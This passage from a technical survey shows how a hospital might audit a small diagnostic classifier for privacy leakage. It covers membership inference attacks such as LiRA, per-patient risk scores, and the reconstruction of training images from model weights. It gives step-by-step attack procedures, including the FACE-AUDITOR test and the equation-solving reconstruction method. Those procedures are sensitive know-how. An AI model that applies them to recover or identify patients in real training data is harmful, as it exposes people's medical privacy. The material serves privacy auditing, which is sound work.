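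This takes the hospital little compute. With head-only training, it can run each scan through the backbone once, save the features and train hundreds of heads on them. FiLM changes the backbone, so the hospital can't reuse features, but each training run involves only fifty scans. The hospital can also query the model just once per scan, because adding flipped or shifted copies hardly helped LiRA against fine-tuned heads, though it strengthens the attack against models trained from scratch.

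In offline LiRA, the attacker can train all the shadow models in advance because none of them uses the candidate record. The attacker then checks whether the target model's score for that record is unusually high for a non-member. Carlini and colleagues found that the offline attack's TPR was at most 20% lower, in relative terms, than the full attack's at an FPR of 0.1%. The gap can be much larger when the target model overfits less. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained image models with strong measures against overfitting in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026). At the same FPR, the full attack found 0.52% of members, while the offline attack found 0.10%, which is no better than guessing.

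Tests on a fine-tuned language model can use the public pretrained version for comparison. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (Jawad, Xiao and Wu, 2026) takes the words or word pieces to which the fine-tuned model gives the lowest probabilities, and counts how often those probabilities are higher than the pretrained model's. On clinical notes, with the small model LLaMA-3.2-1B, this method found 43% of members at an FPR of 1%, compared with 31% for the loss attack.

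An attacker can also use few-shot learning to test for membership. Jiménez-López and colleagues treat "member" and "non-member" as two classes and use one, five or ten known examples of each to learn to tell them apart. In one version, the attacker averages the target model's outputs for each group and assigns a new record to the group with the nearer average. The attack needs no shadow models, but the attacker must already know a few members. The hospital does, and an insurer might know some from patients' own claims.

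The results are hard to interpret because each test used only fifteen members and fifteen non-members. With no false positives allowed, the attacks found no significant leakage. The paper reports significant leakage when about three false positives are allowed, but with fifteen non-members that is an FPR of 20%. An attack with that error rate might work as an early warning, but it could not check the hospital's limit at an FPR of 0.1%.

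### How tests go wrong

**Members and non-members from different sources.** Suppose the hospital tests its finished model on its own fifty training scans and fifty scans from a partner clinic with a different scanner. The model might be more confident on the hospital's scans only because it learned from that scanner's images, and the test would count this as membership leakage. If the scanner difference instead made the model more confident on the clinic's scans, it could hide a real leak. Jebreel and colleagues cite earlier work warning of both errors.

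Language models are especially prone to this problem. If the members are articles written before a model's training cut-off and the non-members are newer, an attack can succeed by recognising recent names and events. Meeus and colleagues criticised the state of such testing in a 2025 review, *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*. As Bai and colleagues report, the review recommends measuring memorisation on fine-tuned models. With these models, the tester can randomly choose which texts to train on. Jawad and colleagues did this by splitting each dataset in half.

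The hospital's plan to train each test model on a random fifty of the hundred patients avoids the problem, because every patient is a member for some models and a non-member for others. A tester who cannot randomise should at least check whether a simple classifier can tell members from non-members using the scans alone. If it can, the test cannot separate the effect of membership from other differences between the groups.

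*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler error that arises when training sets are drawn at random from a small pool. Any two of the hospital's test models share about half their patients, so their scores vary less than they would if every training set contained new people. This makes the attack look stronger than it is. When each model uses a share s of the pool, the variance due to the choice of patients is multiplied by 1 − s, which is one half here.

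In the invented example, if all the variation in scores came from the choice of patients, the hospital would measure a standard deviation of 0.71 instead of 1, and the TPR at an FPR of 1% would appear to be 69% instead of 37%. The simplest correction is to stretch each scan's scores away from their mean, separately for members and non-members, by a factor of 1/√(1 − s), where s is the share of the pool used to train each model. For the hospital, this factor is 1.41. The correction can go too far, because part of the variation comes from randomness in training, which doesn't depend on the pool. Jälkö and colleagues separate the two sources of variation by repeating the test with a different share of the pool.

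**A single likelihood-ratio threshold gives different scans very different false positive rates.** This affects the hospital's plan to pool 50,000 non-member scores to measure an FPR of 0.1%. For the example scan, whose two means are 2 apart, a threshold of 20 gives an FPR of about 0.6%. If the means were only 0.5 apart, the FPR would be practically zero. Jälkö and colleagues found that pooling scores this way overstated the average TPR. They instead subtract each scan's non-member mean from its score and divide by its non-member standard deviation before pooling. If members tend to score lower than non-members, the tester also reverses the sign. With 64 shadow models, this method came close to a reference result that used 4,096.

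A weak attack can make a model look safer than it is. On CIFAR-10 at 128 shots, Attack-P reached a TPR of only 2% at an FPR of 1%, so a tester using it alone might have called the model safe. LiRA reached 12% at the same FPR. Running LiRA with too few shadow models is just as misleading, so a test report should name the attack and the number of shadow models. A result from one attack shows only that the model leaks at least that much, and a later stage of testing can turn it into a lower bound on ε.

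An average reported alone can hide the most exposed patients, so the hospital's specification sets a separate limit for each patient. Jälkö and colleagues cite an experiment in which the average TPR was 4% at an FPR of 0.1%, while the TPR for an individual record reached 99.9%.

Measuring a low false positive rate (FPR) requires many non-members. In Bai and colleagues' shadow-model experiment at 16 shots, LiRA's true positive rate (TPR) was 51% at an FPR of 1% and also at 0.1%. Each model left out only about eighty of the 160 images in the pool. One false positive among eighty is already more than 1%, so both figures are really the TPR with no false positives. Even if a test produces no false positives among fifty independent non-members, the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true FPR of nearly 6%. Supporting a claim that the FPR is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent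 non-members with no false positives. The hospital's 50,000 scores would be enough if they were independent, but they come from only a hundred patients.

Testers often choose the threshold using the target model's own scores and the true membership labels, which an outsider doesn't have. Jebreel and colleagues set it using shadow models instead. For CIFAR-10 models trained from scratch with measures against overfitting, they aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001% and got 0.033% on average. When 1% of candidates were members, about two-thirds of the records LiRA flagged as members were members. For fine-tuned pretrained models, with 10% of candidates being members, about 71% of the flagged records were members.

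The hospital should report results for both a realistic threshold and the best threshold, since the gap shows how much an outsider's uncertainty about the best threshold protects patients. The low TPRs in this study shouldn't reassure the hospital much, because Jebreel and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models on thousands of images per class, while the hospital has ten per class.

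## How the number of examples changes the risk

An attack that almost always succeeds against a model trained on ten images per class can be nearly useless against one trained on thousands. A hospital deciding whether to wait for more patients, or to pool its scans with another clinic's, needs to know how quickly the risk falls as the number of images grows.

### Attacks at 10 to 100 shots

Tobaben and colleagues measured this in 2023 by running LiRA against ResNet-50 models fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. For each number of shots, they trained 257 models, each on a random half of the same pool of images. They attacked each model in turn, using the other 256 as shadow models. The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

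| Shots | Head only | FiLM and head |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.2% | 52.5% |
| 25 | 53.9% | 44.9% |
| 50 | 41.0% | 22.7% |
| 100 | 24.1% | 7.7% |

If the hospital's head leaked as much as the first row shows, an attacker searching the archive of 100,000 scans would find 41 of the fifty patients and wrongly flag about 100 other people, so about two in seven flags would be correct.

These percentages are probably somewhat too high because the models' training sets overlap, the problem Jälkö and colleagues identified. The TPR also depends on training settings. In later experiments with the same backbone and dataset, Tobaben, Ito and colleagues measured a TPR with head-only training of 38% at 32 shots and 27% at 64, compared with the roughly 50% and 35% expected from the 2023 results.

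FiLM leaked less than head-only training at every size in the 2023 experiments. The suggested reason is that FiLM generalises better, so the training images stand out less. Other results are mixed. Bai and colleagues found little difference between the two on CIFAR-10. In the later experiments by Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, again at an FPR of 0.1%, FiLM leaked less on satellite images (a TPR of 14% against 28% at 8 shots) and about the same on photographs of cats and dogs. It leaked more on PatchCamelyon's tissue images (7.6% against 2.2% at 256 shots). The tissue images are the closest of these to lung scans, so the hospital should not count on FiLM to lower its risk.

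### Why one example matters less in a larger dataset

Tobaben, Ito and colleagues explain the decline using the simplified classifier described earlier, which stores the average m̂ of the S training examples in each class. They assume that the examples of a class follow a bell curve around its true centre m. To test whether x was one of the S examples, the attacker computes the score ⟨x, m̂⟩. Replacing another example of the class with x raises this score, on average, by

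⟨x, x − m⟩ / S.

This is the scan's pull on the score, and x − m is whatever distinguishes the scan from the centre of its class.

The score also depends on which other patients happened to be in the training set, and this variation is the noise that hides the scan. Its standard deviation is √(xᵀΣx / S), where the covariance matrix Σ describes how examples vary around the centre of the class. Averaging reduces this noise more slowly than it reduces the pull. Going from ten scans to a thousand divides the pull by 100 but the noise by only 10. The ratio of pull to noise,

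r = |⟨x, x − m⟩| / (√S · √(xᵀΣx)),

therefore falls by a factor of 10, which is the square root of 100.

This ratio determines how well LiRA can do. If Φ(u) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below u, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, then

TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + r).

When r is zero, the TPR equals the FPR and the attacker is guessing. When r is small, the excess, TPR − FPR, is nearly proportional to r and so falls as 1/√S. Taking natural logarithms gives the theorem that Tobaben, Ito and colleagues prove for large S:

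log(TPR − FPR) ≈ −½ log S − ½ [Φ⁻¹(FPR)]² + log( |⟨x, x − m⟩| / (√(xᵀΣx) · √(2π)) ).

The first term is the effect of the number of examples, and quadrupling S halves the excess. The second is the effect of the false positive rate. An attacker who must keep that rate low has less room to beat guessing. The third depends on the individual record and is larger for a scan that lies far from the centre of its class in a direction where other scans vary little. The number of classes does not appear in the formula. Averaging over all records gives a law of the same form for the whole dataset.

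The full theorem also has a correction term, which is large with only ten scans and vanishes as S grows. If a scan has r = 2 at ten shots, as in the invented LiRA example, the TPR is 14% at an FPR of 0.1%. At 1,000 shots, r is 0.2 and the TPR is 0.19%, so the excess of TPR over FPR has fallen about 150-fold instead of the tenfold predicted by the 1/√S rule. Between 1,000 and 100,000 shots, it falls only another 13-fold. The rule therefore works well only once the attack is already weak. Before that, the risk can fall much faster, especially at a strict FPR.

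### What the experiments found

To see whether real models follow the same law, Tobaben, Ito and colleagues trained heads on a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). They used six image datasets with 2 to 100 classes and between 8 and 65,536 shots, and attacked each model using LiRA with 256 shadow models. They then fitted the equation

log₁₀(TPR − FPR) = β_S log₁₀ S + β_C log₁₀ C + β₀,

where C is the number of classes. The theory predicts a β_S of −0.5 and a β_C of zero.

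| FPR | Shots (β_S) | Classes (β_C) | Constant (β₀) | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.506 | 0.090 | 0.314 | 95% |
| 1% | −0.555 | 0.182 | 0.083 | 95% |
| 0.1% | −0.627 | 0.300 | −0.173 | 93% |

At an FPR of 10%, the slope for shots almost exactly matches the theory. At lower FPRs it is steeper, as expected from the correction term. With ten times as many examples, the excess at an FPR of 0.1% is about 4.2 times smaller, whereas a slope of −0.5 would make it 3.2 times smaller. RMIA also followed a power law, though less steadily at low FPRs.

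For the hospital's five diseases, with ten patients per disease, the last row gives a TPR of about 26%, nearly a hundred times the 0.27% limit in the hospital's specification. The TPR would fall to 17% with twenty patients per disease and to 6% with a hundred.

Adding classes increases the risk, but less strongly than adding shots reduces it. Doubling the number of classes raises the fitted excess by 23% at an FPR of 0.1%, while doubling the number of shots lowers it by 35%. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues also tested the effect of classes separately, using random subsets of the classes with 32 shots per class. On CIFAR-100, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% rose from 3.5% with two classes to 21% with 64, a larger increase than the fitted equation implies. The trend was uneven, and on a set of aerial scenes the TPR fell from 15% with eight classes to 11% with sixteen.

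The total size of the hospital's dataset is therefore a poor guide to the risk. Adding a sixth disease with ten patients would make the dataset larger, but the first five diseases would still have ten shots each, and their data might leak slightly more.

The equation also worked fairly well on models it had not been fitted to. For heads trained on a ResNet-50, it explained 91% of the variation at an FPR of 10% and 79% at 0.1%. Its predictions for FiLM were good overall, but PatchCamelyon was again an exception. At 256 shots and an FPR of 0.1%, it predicted a TPR of 2.7%, about a third of the measured 7.6%.

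### A worked prediction

A tester can also extrapolate from a single measurement. On PatchCamelyon with 32 shots, LiRA's TPR was 8.0% at an FPR of 0.1%, which is an excess of 0.079. Suppose the number of shots rises a hundredfold, to 3,200. With the theoretical slope of −0.5, the excess shrinks by a factor of √100 = 10, and

TPR ≈ 0.079/10 + 0.001 = 0.0089, or 0.89%.

With the fitted slope of −0.627, it shrinks by a factor of 100^0.627 ≈ 18, and

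TPR ≈ 0.079/18 + 0.001 = 0.0054, or 0.54%.

The measured TPR was 0.9% at 2,048 shots and 0.7% at 4,096, so the true value at 3,200 is probably near 0.8%. The theoretical slope is more accurate here because the fitted slope combines six datasets and may not match any one of them. By either calculation, a model trained on 3,200 examples per class would still have at least twice the TPR the hospital allows.

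### How many examples would be enough

Tobaben, Ito and colleagues used the equation to estimate how many shots it would take for LiRA's average TPR to fall to the maximum allowed by a differential privacy guarantee. The table shows their estimates for two classes, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The last column shows the number of shots at which the TPR they measured on PatchCamelyon, a two-class dataset, fell below that maximum.

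| FPR | Cap on TPR at ε = 1 | Estimated shots needed | Where PatchCamelyon crossed the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 160 | Between 32 and 256 |
| 1% | 2.7% | 2,700 | Between 4,096 and 8,192 |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 19,000 | Between 8,192 and 32,768 |

The estimates are about the right size, though the one for an FPR of 1% is too low for this dataset. They are also sensitive to the slope. Using the theoretical slope to extrapolate from PatchCamelyon's result at 32 shots would give about 67,000 shots for the last row instead of 19,000.

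With five classes, the hospital would need about 29,000 scans of each disease to meet its limit at an FPR of 0.1%, according to the same equation. If overlapping training sets inflated the measured excess by a factor of 1.41, the most that Jälkö and colleagues' simple correction allows for, the number needed would fall by roughly 40%. That is still far more than a hospital could collect for a rare disease.

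Repeat scans of the same patients would not help much either. If the hospital scanned each of its ten patients with disease C ten times, it would have 100 scans, but each patient would still contribute a tenth of the average. For a test of the privacy risk to patients rather than to individual scans, the relevant number of shots is closer to ten than to 100.

### Why meeting the cap is not a guarantee

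A model with 160 shots per class meets the ε = 1 cap only at an FPR of 10%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the fitted equation gives a TPR of about 3.5%, thirteen times the cap at that rate. Differential privacy would impose the cap at every FPR and for every record. These estimates are only averages, and the most exposed people need far larger datasets to meet the cap.

The estimates also cover only LiRA, which is the best possible attack on the simplified classifier but not necessarily on real networks. A model trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 would usually leak much less than the cap allows, so 19,000 shots do not provide the same protection as that training. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues add that, with a good pretrained model and this many examples per class, differential privacy often barely reduces accuracy. Organisations with enough data to consider relying on the power law can therefore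 often train with differential privacy and get its guarantee as well.

The power law also depends on the attacker not knowing the other training records. In the derivation, the noise that hides a scan comes entirely from uncertainty about who else was in the dataset, so it disappears for an attacker who knows every other record. Bai and colleagues saw a related effect in practice when they tested the inverse Hessian attack, which assumes this knowledge. Its success rose and fell as the number of shots grew instead of declining steadily. A hospital that pools data with other clinics should not use the power law to estimate what those clinics could infer about its patients.

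Models trained from scratch may not follow the law. The law holds only if the gap between a record's scores with and without training, measured relative to the noise, shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. A large network that learns all its parameters from the sensitive data might memorise a particular image however many others are in the dataset, so the gap would not vanish. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues compared their equation with Carlini and colleagues' results for networks trained from scratch, at an FPR of 0.1%. For CIFAR-10 with 2,500 shots, the equation gives a TPR of 1.1%, but the attack reached 8.4%. For CIFAR-100 with 250 shots, the equation gives 8.5%, and the attack reached 27.6%. Part of the difference may come from the attack, because Carlini and colleagues queried each model with several altered copies of an image. But if another hospital trained the backbone from scratch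 on its own patients' scans, the equation would probably understate the risk to those patients.

Training methods can also change the risk for the same number of examples. Jebreel and colleagues ran experiments on CIFAR-10 with thousands of images per class. For models trained from scratch, LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 10.3% with ordinary training and 2.7% with stronger measures against overfitting. Combining such measures with a pretrained model lowered it to 0.52%, about half what the power-law equation gives for a dataset of that size.

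## Finding the individuals most at risk

The hospital can check its separate limit for each patient without training more models, because the 1,000 models it already plans to train will provide the necessary scores.

### Scoring each person

Each of the hundred patients in the hospital's test pool is a member for about 500 of those models and a non-member for the rest. The tester runs a patient's scan through every model, converts the probability of the correct diagnosis to LiRA's score and compares the two groups of scores. If both groups roughly follow bell curves, the AUC for that scan is

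AUC = Φ( (μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²) ),

where μ_in and σ_in are the mean and standard deviation of the scores from models trained with the scan, and μ_out and σ_out are those from models trained without it. Knolle and colleagues used this formula to audit medical models patient by patient. In the invented LiRA example, with means of 4 and 2 and standard deviations of 1, it gives 0.92.

An AUC for one person averages over models, not people, so an exposed minority can't be lost in the average. It still has to be converted to error rates. With equal standard deviations, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a TPR of 50% at an FPR of 1%, and 22% at 0.1%. The hospital's limit for each patient, a TPR of 2.7% at an FPR of 1%, corresponds to an AUC of only 0.61.

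The formula also gives steadier results than counting the few non-member scores above a threshold. With 500 models in each group, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.02. But the translation into a TPR relies on the bell curves being accurate far from their centres.

Knolle and colleagues at first drew their training sets record by record instead of keeping each patient's records together, and found that this underestimated the risk to patients with several similar records. They then gave each patient the highest AUC among that patient's records, since detecting one record is enough to reveal the patient.

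A patient's highest single-scan AUC can understate the risk from an attacker who combines the patient's scans. In the earlier example of a patient with eight scans, every scan has an AUC of 0.76. If the tester averages the eight scores within each model and applies the formula to the averages, the patient's AUC rises to 0.83 when the scans' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.98 when they are independent. But averaging can dilute the evidence if only one scan is unusual, so the hospital should compute both AUCs for each patient and use the higher one.

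The highest score among a hundred patients will be partly due to luck. The hospital can remove this selection bias by training a fresh batch of models and retesting the patients who scored highest.

### Seven clinical datasets

Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on each of seven datasets, using a random half of the patients each time.

| Dataset | Type of record | Records | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
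| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 224,313 | 64,539 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 377,110 | 65,379 |
| EMBED | Mammograms | 360,159 | 19,429 |
| FairVision | Images of the retina | 28,542 | 28,542 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | Photographs of skin conditions | 16,523 | Unknown |
| PTB-XL | Electrocardiograms | 21,799 | 18,869 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Emergency-department records | 418,007 | 201,213 |

The main experiments used small networks of about 1.5 million parameters, trained with measures against overfitting. These models diagnosed nearly as well as published ones. Across all records, LiRA did little better than guessing, but in every dataset the audit found a small group of highly vulnerable patients, and for some of them the attack was almost always right. Daniel Rückert, one of the study's senior authors, called this "not a tolerable risk" in the Technical University of Munich's account of the work,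 *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026). He and his colleagues want developers to assess the risk to each patient before releasing a model.

The scores may be somewhat too high because the models' training sets overlap. If all the variation came from the choice of patients, the correction described earlier would lower a patient's AUC of 0.95 to 0.88, which is still far over the hospital's limit.

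Knolle and colleagues also attacked two public chest X-ray models without training any models themselves, using RMIA with one downloaded model for comparison. The attacks reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65 over all records. The members and non-members came from different hospitals, so these AUCs may partly reflect differences between the hospitals' images.

### Larger models and pretrained models

The number of highly exposed people rose steeply with more powerful models. The table shows the share of Fitzpatrick 17k images with an AUC of at least 0.95. This dataset doesn't identify patients, so the audit treated each image as a separate person.

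| Network | Image size in pixels | Images with an AUC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-2, a small residual network | 64 × 64 | None |
| WRN-40-4, a larger one | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

Knolle and colleagues attribute the rise in exposure to model capacity, but the largest increase, a hundredfold, came from giving the same transformer larger images. The extra detail probably makes individual photographs easier to tell apart. The transformers also had a different architecture from the residual networks and, unlike them, were pretrained. All the models used training settings chosen for the smallest network, and these settings may have suited the others less well. Exposure rose similarly on CheXpert but stayed lower.

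The paper describes only the transformers as pretrained, on more than 14 million everyday images, so the residual networks behind the main results presumably started from scratch. Those results show that an average can hide exposed patients, but they don't predict how many a fine-tuned model would expose. The last row of the table is closer to the hospital's case, and its result is the worst. Pretraining did not protect the people in that row, even though each model trained on about 8,000 images in three classes, far more per class than the hospital's ten scans. A hospital that trains only a head or a FiLM adapter might see a different rate, and it can find out only by testing its own model.

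### Which groups are most exposed

To see who was at greatest risk, Knolle and colleagues compared the 1% of records with the highest AUCs to the whole dataset. In the emergency-department data, patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, were 2.3 times as common among the most exposed records as in the dataset overall. Black patients were 31% more common and cancer patients 18% more common.

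The most extreme result came from the mammograms, where images with findings suspicious of cancer were nearly thirteen times as common among the most exposed records as in the whole dataset. The models were trained to predict only breast density, so their training labels didn't show which women had a suspicious finding. Images of extremely dense breasts were 8.6 times as common. Most of the heavily over-represented groups made up less than 20% of their dataset, but the correlation between group size and risk was only weak to moderate, so a tester can't find the exposed patients just by looking for small groups.

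Patients with a rare diagnosis form a small group that the model has to learn explicitly. Hu, Pang and colleagues studied such classes in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in the Long Tail*, using a version of CIFAR-10 with 2,500 images in the largest class and five in the smallest. They adapted a pretrained ViT-B/16 in six ways, including head-only training and LoRA, and reached over 90% accuracy on new images in every class. For the largest class, LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell to about 0.1%, the same as guessing. For the smallest class, it was still 54% with LoRA, the adaptation method that leaked least.

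The real gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because Hu and colleagues appear to have measured the FPR separately for each class. With five non-members, a tester can measure only the share of members that score above all five, not the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. Random scores would put one member in six above all five, so the 54% should be compared with about 17%. The same problem affects their test of differential privacy. At ε = 2.95 they report a TPR of 25% for the smallest class, but a valid guarantee at that level caps the TPR at 1.9% when the FPR really is 0.1%. The 25% is not much better than guessing and doesn't show that the protection failed.

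A class of 25 images gives firmer evidence. In a network trained from scratch, about 30% of the class's members scored above all of its non-members, compared with the 4% expected from guessing. So rare classes do leak more, and better accuracy on them doesn't remove the risk.

### How slowly the worst case improves

More examples per class also reduce the risk to the most exposed people, but much more slowly. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues trained 257 heads on PatchCamelyon's tissue images at each dataset size, computed the TPR for every image, and ranked the images by risk. At fixed positions in the ranking, the excess of TPR over FPR fell as examples were added, with slopes between −0.48 and −0.57, close to the −0.5 that theory predicts. For the most exposed image, the slope was only −0.27, which means that halving the excess takes about thirteen times as many examples instead of four times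 as many.

The simplified classifier suggests why. A record's risk depends on r, the ratio of its influence on the model to the noise that hides it. An extreme outlier's r follows the same square-root rule as any other record's, but it starts so high that the TPR hardly falls at first. If r is 20 at ten shots, it is still 2 at 1,000 shots, and an attacker who accepts an FPR of 10% detects the record 76% of the time. The TPR doesn't drop to 14% until around 100,000 shots, where r is 0.2.

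Tobaben, Ito and colleagues extended the fitted line to estimate that the most exposed image would need about 7 million examples per class to meet the ε = 1 cap at an FPR of 10%, while the average image would need 160. The larger figure is very rough because it is over a hundred times the biggest dataset they tested. The slope steepened to −0.35 above 32,768 shots, and if that continued, the most exposed image would need about 2.4 million examples per class.

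Measurement noise may also have exaggerated the worst case. Each image was a member for only about 128 of the 257 models, so its measured TPR has a standard error of at least 2.7 percentage points when the true value is 10%. Among 100,000 images that did not leak at all, the highest measured TPR would typically exceed the true value by more than ten points. This error doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, so it would flatten the slope. A requirement a hundred times lower would still be 70,000 examples per class.

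### Detecting a person without the exact training record

So far the attacker has had a copy of the scan used in training. An insurer is more likely to have a different scan of the same patient. Research on face recognition covers the equivalent problem, in which someone wants to know whether a company used their photographs but may not know which ones it collected.

A few-shot face recognition system is trained on many people's photographs to turn each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves embeddings of the same person closer together and embeddings of different people further apart. The operator can then enrol a new person with a few photographs and no further training. *User-Level Membership Inference Attack against Metric Embedding Learning* (2022) showed that the embeddings of people in the training data form tighter clusters than those of other people, even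 when the tester uses photographs that were not used in training.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *FACE-AUDITOR*, built a test that needs only the similarity scores a system returns, not the embeddings. The tester:

1. divides a separate collection of people into members and non-members, and sets aside half of each member's photographs;
2. trains a shadow model on the members' other photographs;
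3. asks the shadow model how similar different photographs of the same person are, using only the set-aside ones for members;
4. measures how similar those photographs are as plain images, so that two nearly identical pictures don't count as evidence of training;
5. trains a small classifier to recognise members from both sets of similarities;
6. makes the same comparisons on the suspect system, using any available photographs of the person in question.

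The test's best accuracy was 99%, on small networks. Accuracy doesn't show how well the test performs at a low false positive rate (FPR), where it wrongly identifies few people.

A much larger study shows that the signal weakens as models are trained on more people. Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition*, trained 180 models from scratch and measured how tightly each person's photographs clustered. Among the models trained longest, the best single measure had an AUC of at least 0.99 when the training set contained 1,000 people, but only 0.64 to 0.73 when it contained 100,000. Combining four measures raised the AUC for 100,000 people to 0.68 to 0.80.

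Those figures use non-members from the same collection as the members. Öztürk and Marcel also tested the models on people from other collections, whose photographs differed in pose or quality, and the leak looked much larger. They estimate that including faces in profile among the non-members' photographs would raise an AUC of 0.71 by 0.26, and that lowering the image quality would raise it by 0.22, so either change could make a modest leak look almost perfect.

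The same problem makes a result on heart recordings hard to interpret. In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) tested models pretrained on electrocardiograms without diagnostic labels. They split each person's recording into ten-second windows, averaged the embeddings of up to 2,000 windows, and measured how close that average was to those of known members. For two of the four kinds of model, this attack identified every member in two small cohorts at a target false positive rate of 1%. In the largest dataset, it identified 26% to 28% of members for the same two kinds of model.

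One of the two small cohorts has recordings from only about fifteen heart-failure patients, too few to measure an FPR of 1%. All the non-members also came from other datasets, with different recording equipment and often different illnesses, so the attack may simply have recognised the cohort. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that revealing which institution's patients a model learned from is itself a privacy risk, which is a fair point for a heart-failure cohort. But to show that the model reveals who took part, a tester would have to leave some of the cohort's own patients out of pretraining and check whether the attack can tell them from the rest. A hospital that builds on such a model should ask the model's developer for that test, because the people at risk are in the pretraining data and the hospital cannot run the test on its own patients.

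## Testing whether training images can be reconstructed

An attacker can try to reconstruct training images without any patient's scan, using only the published model and a general idea of what lung scans look like. Researchers have developed two main ways to reconstruct the images from a classifier's weights. One solves an equation that links the weights to the images, and the other trains a second network to turn weights into images.

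### Solving an equation for the images

Suppose a network sorts images into two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and training continues long after the network has classified every training image correctly. The weights keep growing, but the proportions between them settle down. For a family of simple networks, theorists have proved that the settled parameters satisfy, up to an overall scale,

θ = λ₁y₁∇Φ(x₁) + … + λₙyₙ∇Φ(xₙ).

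Here θ is the network's parameters, xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its label and Φ is the network's output. The gradient ∇Φ(xᵢ) describes how the output for that image changes when each parameter changes slightly. The multipliers λᵢ are zero or positive. The trained parameters are therefore a weighted sum of contributions from individual training images.

An attacker who has the weights knows θ and can search for images that satisfy the equation. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, introduced this attack. The attacker:

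1. creates at least twice as many candidate images as the training set could contain, fills them with random pixels, and gives half of them each label;
2. gives each candidate a random multiplier;
3. adds up the candidates' contributions and measures how far the total is from θ;
4. repeatedly adjusts the pixels and multipliers to shrink that distance, with penalties for negative multipliers and impossible pixel values.

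Haim and colleagues trained a network to separate animals from vehicles using 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, and recovered recognisable versions of dozens of them. The formula gives one equation per parameter, or about 4.07 million equations for this network. Each picture has 3,072 unknown pixel values and one unknown multiplier, for a total of about 1.54 million unknowns. With so many more equations than unknowns, a search could plausibly find the real pictures.

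The attack can recover only images on the margin, which are the training images closest to the boundary between the classes. The other images have multipliers of zero, so they drop out of the equation. In a medical model, the most exposed patients would probably be those whose scans are hardest to classify.

This experiment was far from ordinary practice, as the network trained for a million passes through the data and classified only 77.6% of new pictures correctly. In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) attacked more useful models. They trained small classifiers on features produced by large public backbones, including CLIP, which learned from captioned images, and DINO, which learned from unlabeled images. Each classifier had one hidden layer of 500 units and learned from 100 photographs, either of food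 or of living things. All but one of the two-class models were over 95% accurate on new photographs.

Against these models, the search recovers features instead of pixels. To turn a set of features into a picture, the attacker adjusts an image until the backbone produces nearly the same features from it. (For CLIP, Oz and colleagues used an image generator instead.) Adjusting one image takes about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The search produces at least 25,000 candidates, so converting them all would take about 17 months.

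Good candidates tend to form clusters, presumably because searches from different random starting points arrive at the same real image. Oz and colleagues sorted 25,000 candidates into 1,000 clusters, averaged the candidates in each of the 45 largest, and converted only those averages into pictures, which takes less than a day. The pictures resembled real training photographs. In their main experiments, they instead chose candidates by comparing them with the true training features, which an outsider couldn't do.

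The attack would probably work less well on the hospital's model. Oz and colleagues found that it worked poorly on linear heads, and that convolutional backbones, which include ResNet-50, were harder to invert than transformers. Linear heads may be harder to attack because each parameter gives one equation, and they have few parameters. A two-class model in their experiments had about 385,000 parameters and 76,900 unknowns, or about five equations per unknown. The hospital's head has 10,245 parameters, while the features and multipliers of fifty scans make 102,450 unknowns, or ten per equation.

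Even with plenty of equations, the solution may not be unique. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proved that an attacker with no prior knowledge of the data faces infinitely many false training sets that satisfy the formula exactly. A false set can be made by merging two images that have the same label and activate the same neurons, or by splitting one image into two that lie on opposite sides of it.

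In a two-layer network, the false images can be arbitrarily far from the real ones if the training data don't span every direction. Each neuron's weights are then a combination of the training images, so moving a candidate at right angles to all of them doesn't change any neuron's output. Fifty scans span at most 50 of 2,048 feature dimensions, which leaves at least 1,998 for false solutions.

However, a real attacker has prior knowledge, such as the range of possible pixel values and the general appearance of lungs. When Refael and colleagues gave the attacker less accurate knowledge of the data's range, the reconstructions got worse. The theorem is therefore a poor reason to publish a model when everybody knows what kind of images it was trained on.

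The two studies disagree about the effect of longer training. Refael and colleagues conclude that more fully trained networks are harder to attack, but Oz and colleagues recovered more images as training went on. The number of recovered images levelled off after about 2,000 steps, while accuracy on new photographs was still rising. A hospital shouldn't count on the length of training to protect a classifier.

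### Training a network to turn weights into images

The hospital's head has too few parameters to determine fifty unknown scans in this way, but more than enough to determine one. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes relied on this in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022), where the attacker already has every training record except one. The attacker trains a second network, the reconstructor, to work out the missing record from the model's weights. According to Maciazek and Allison in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime* (2025), the attack fails without the exact random weights from which training began.

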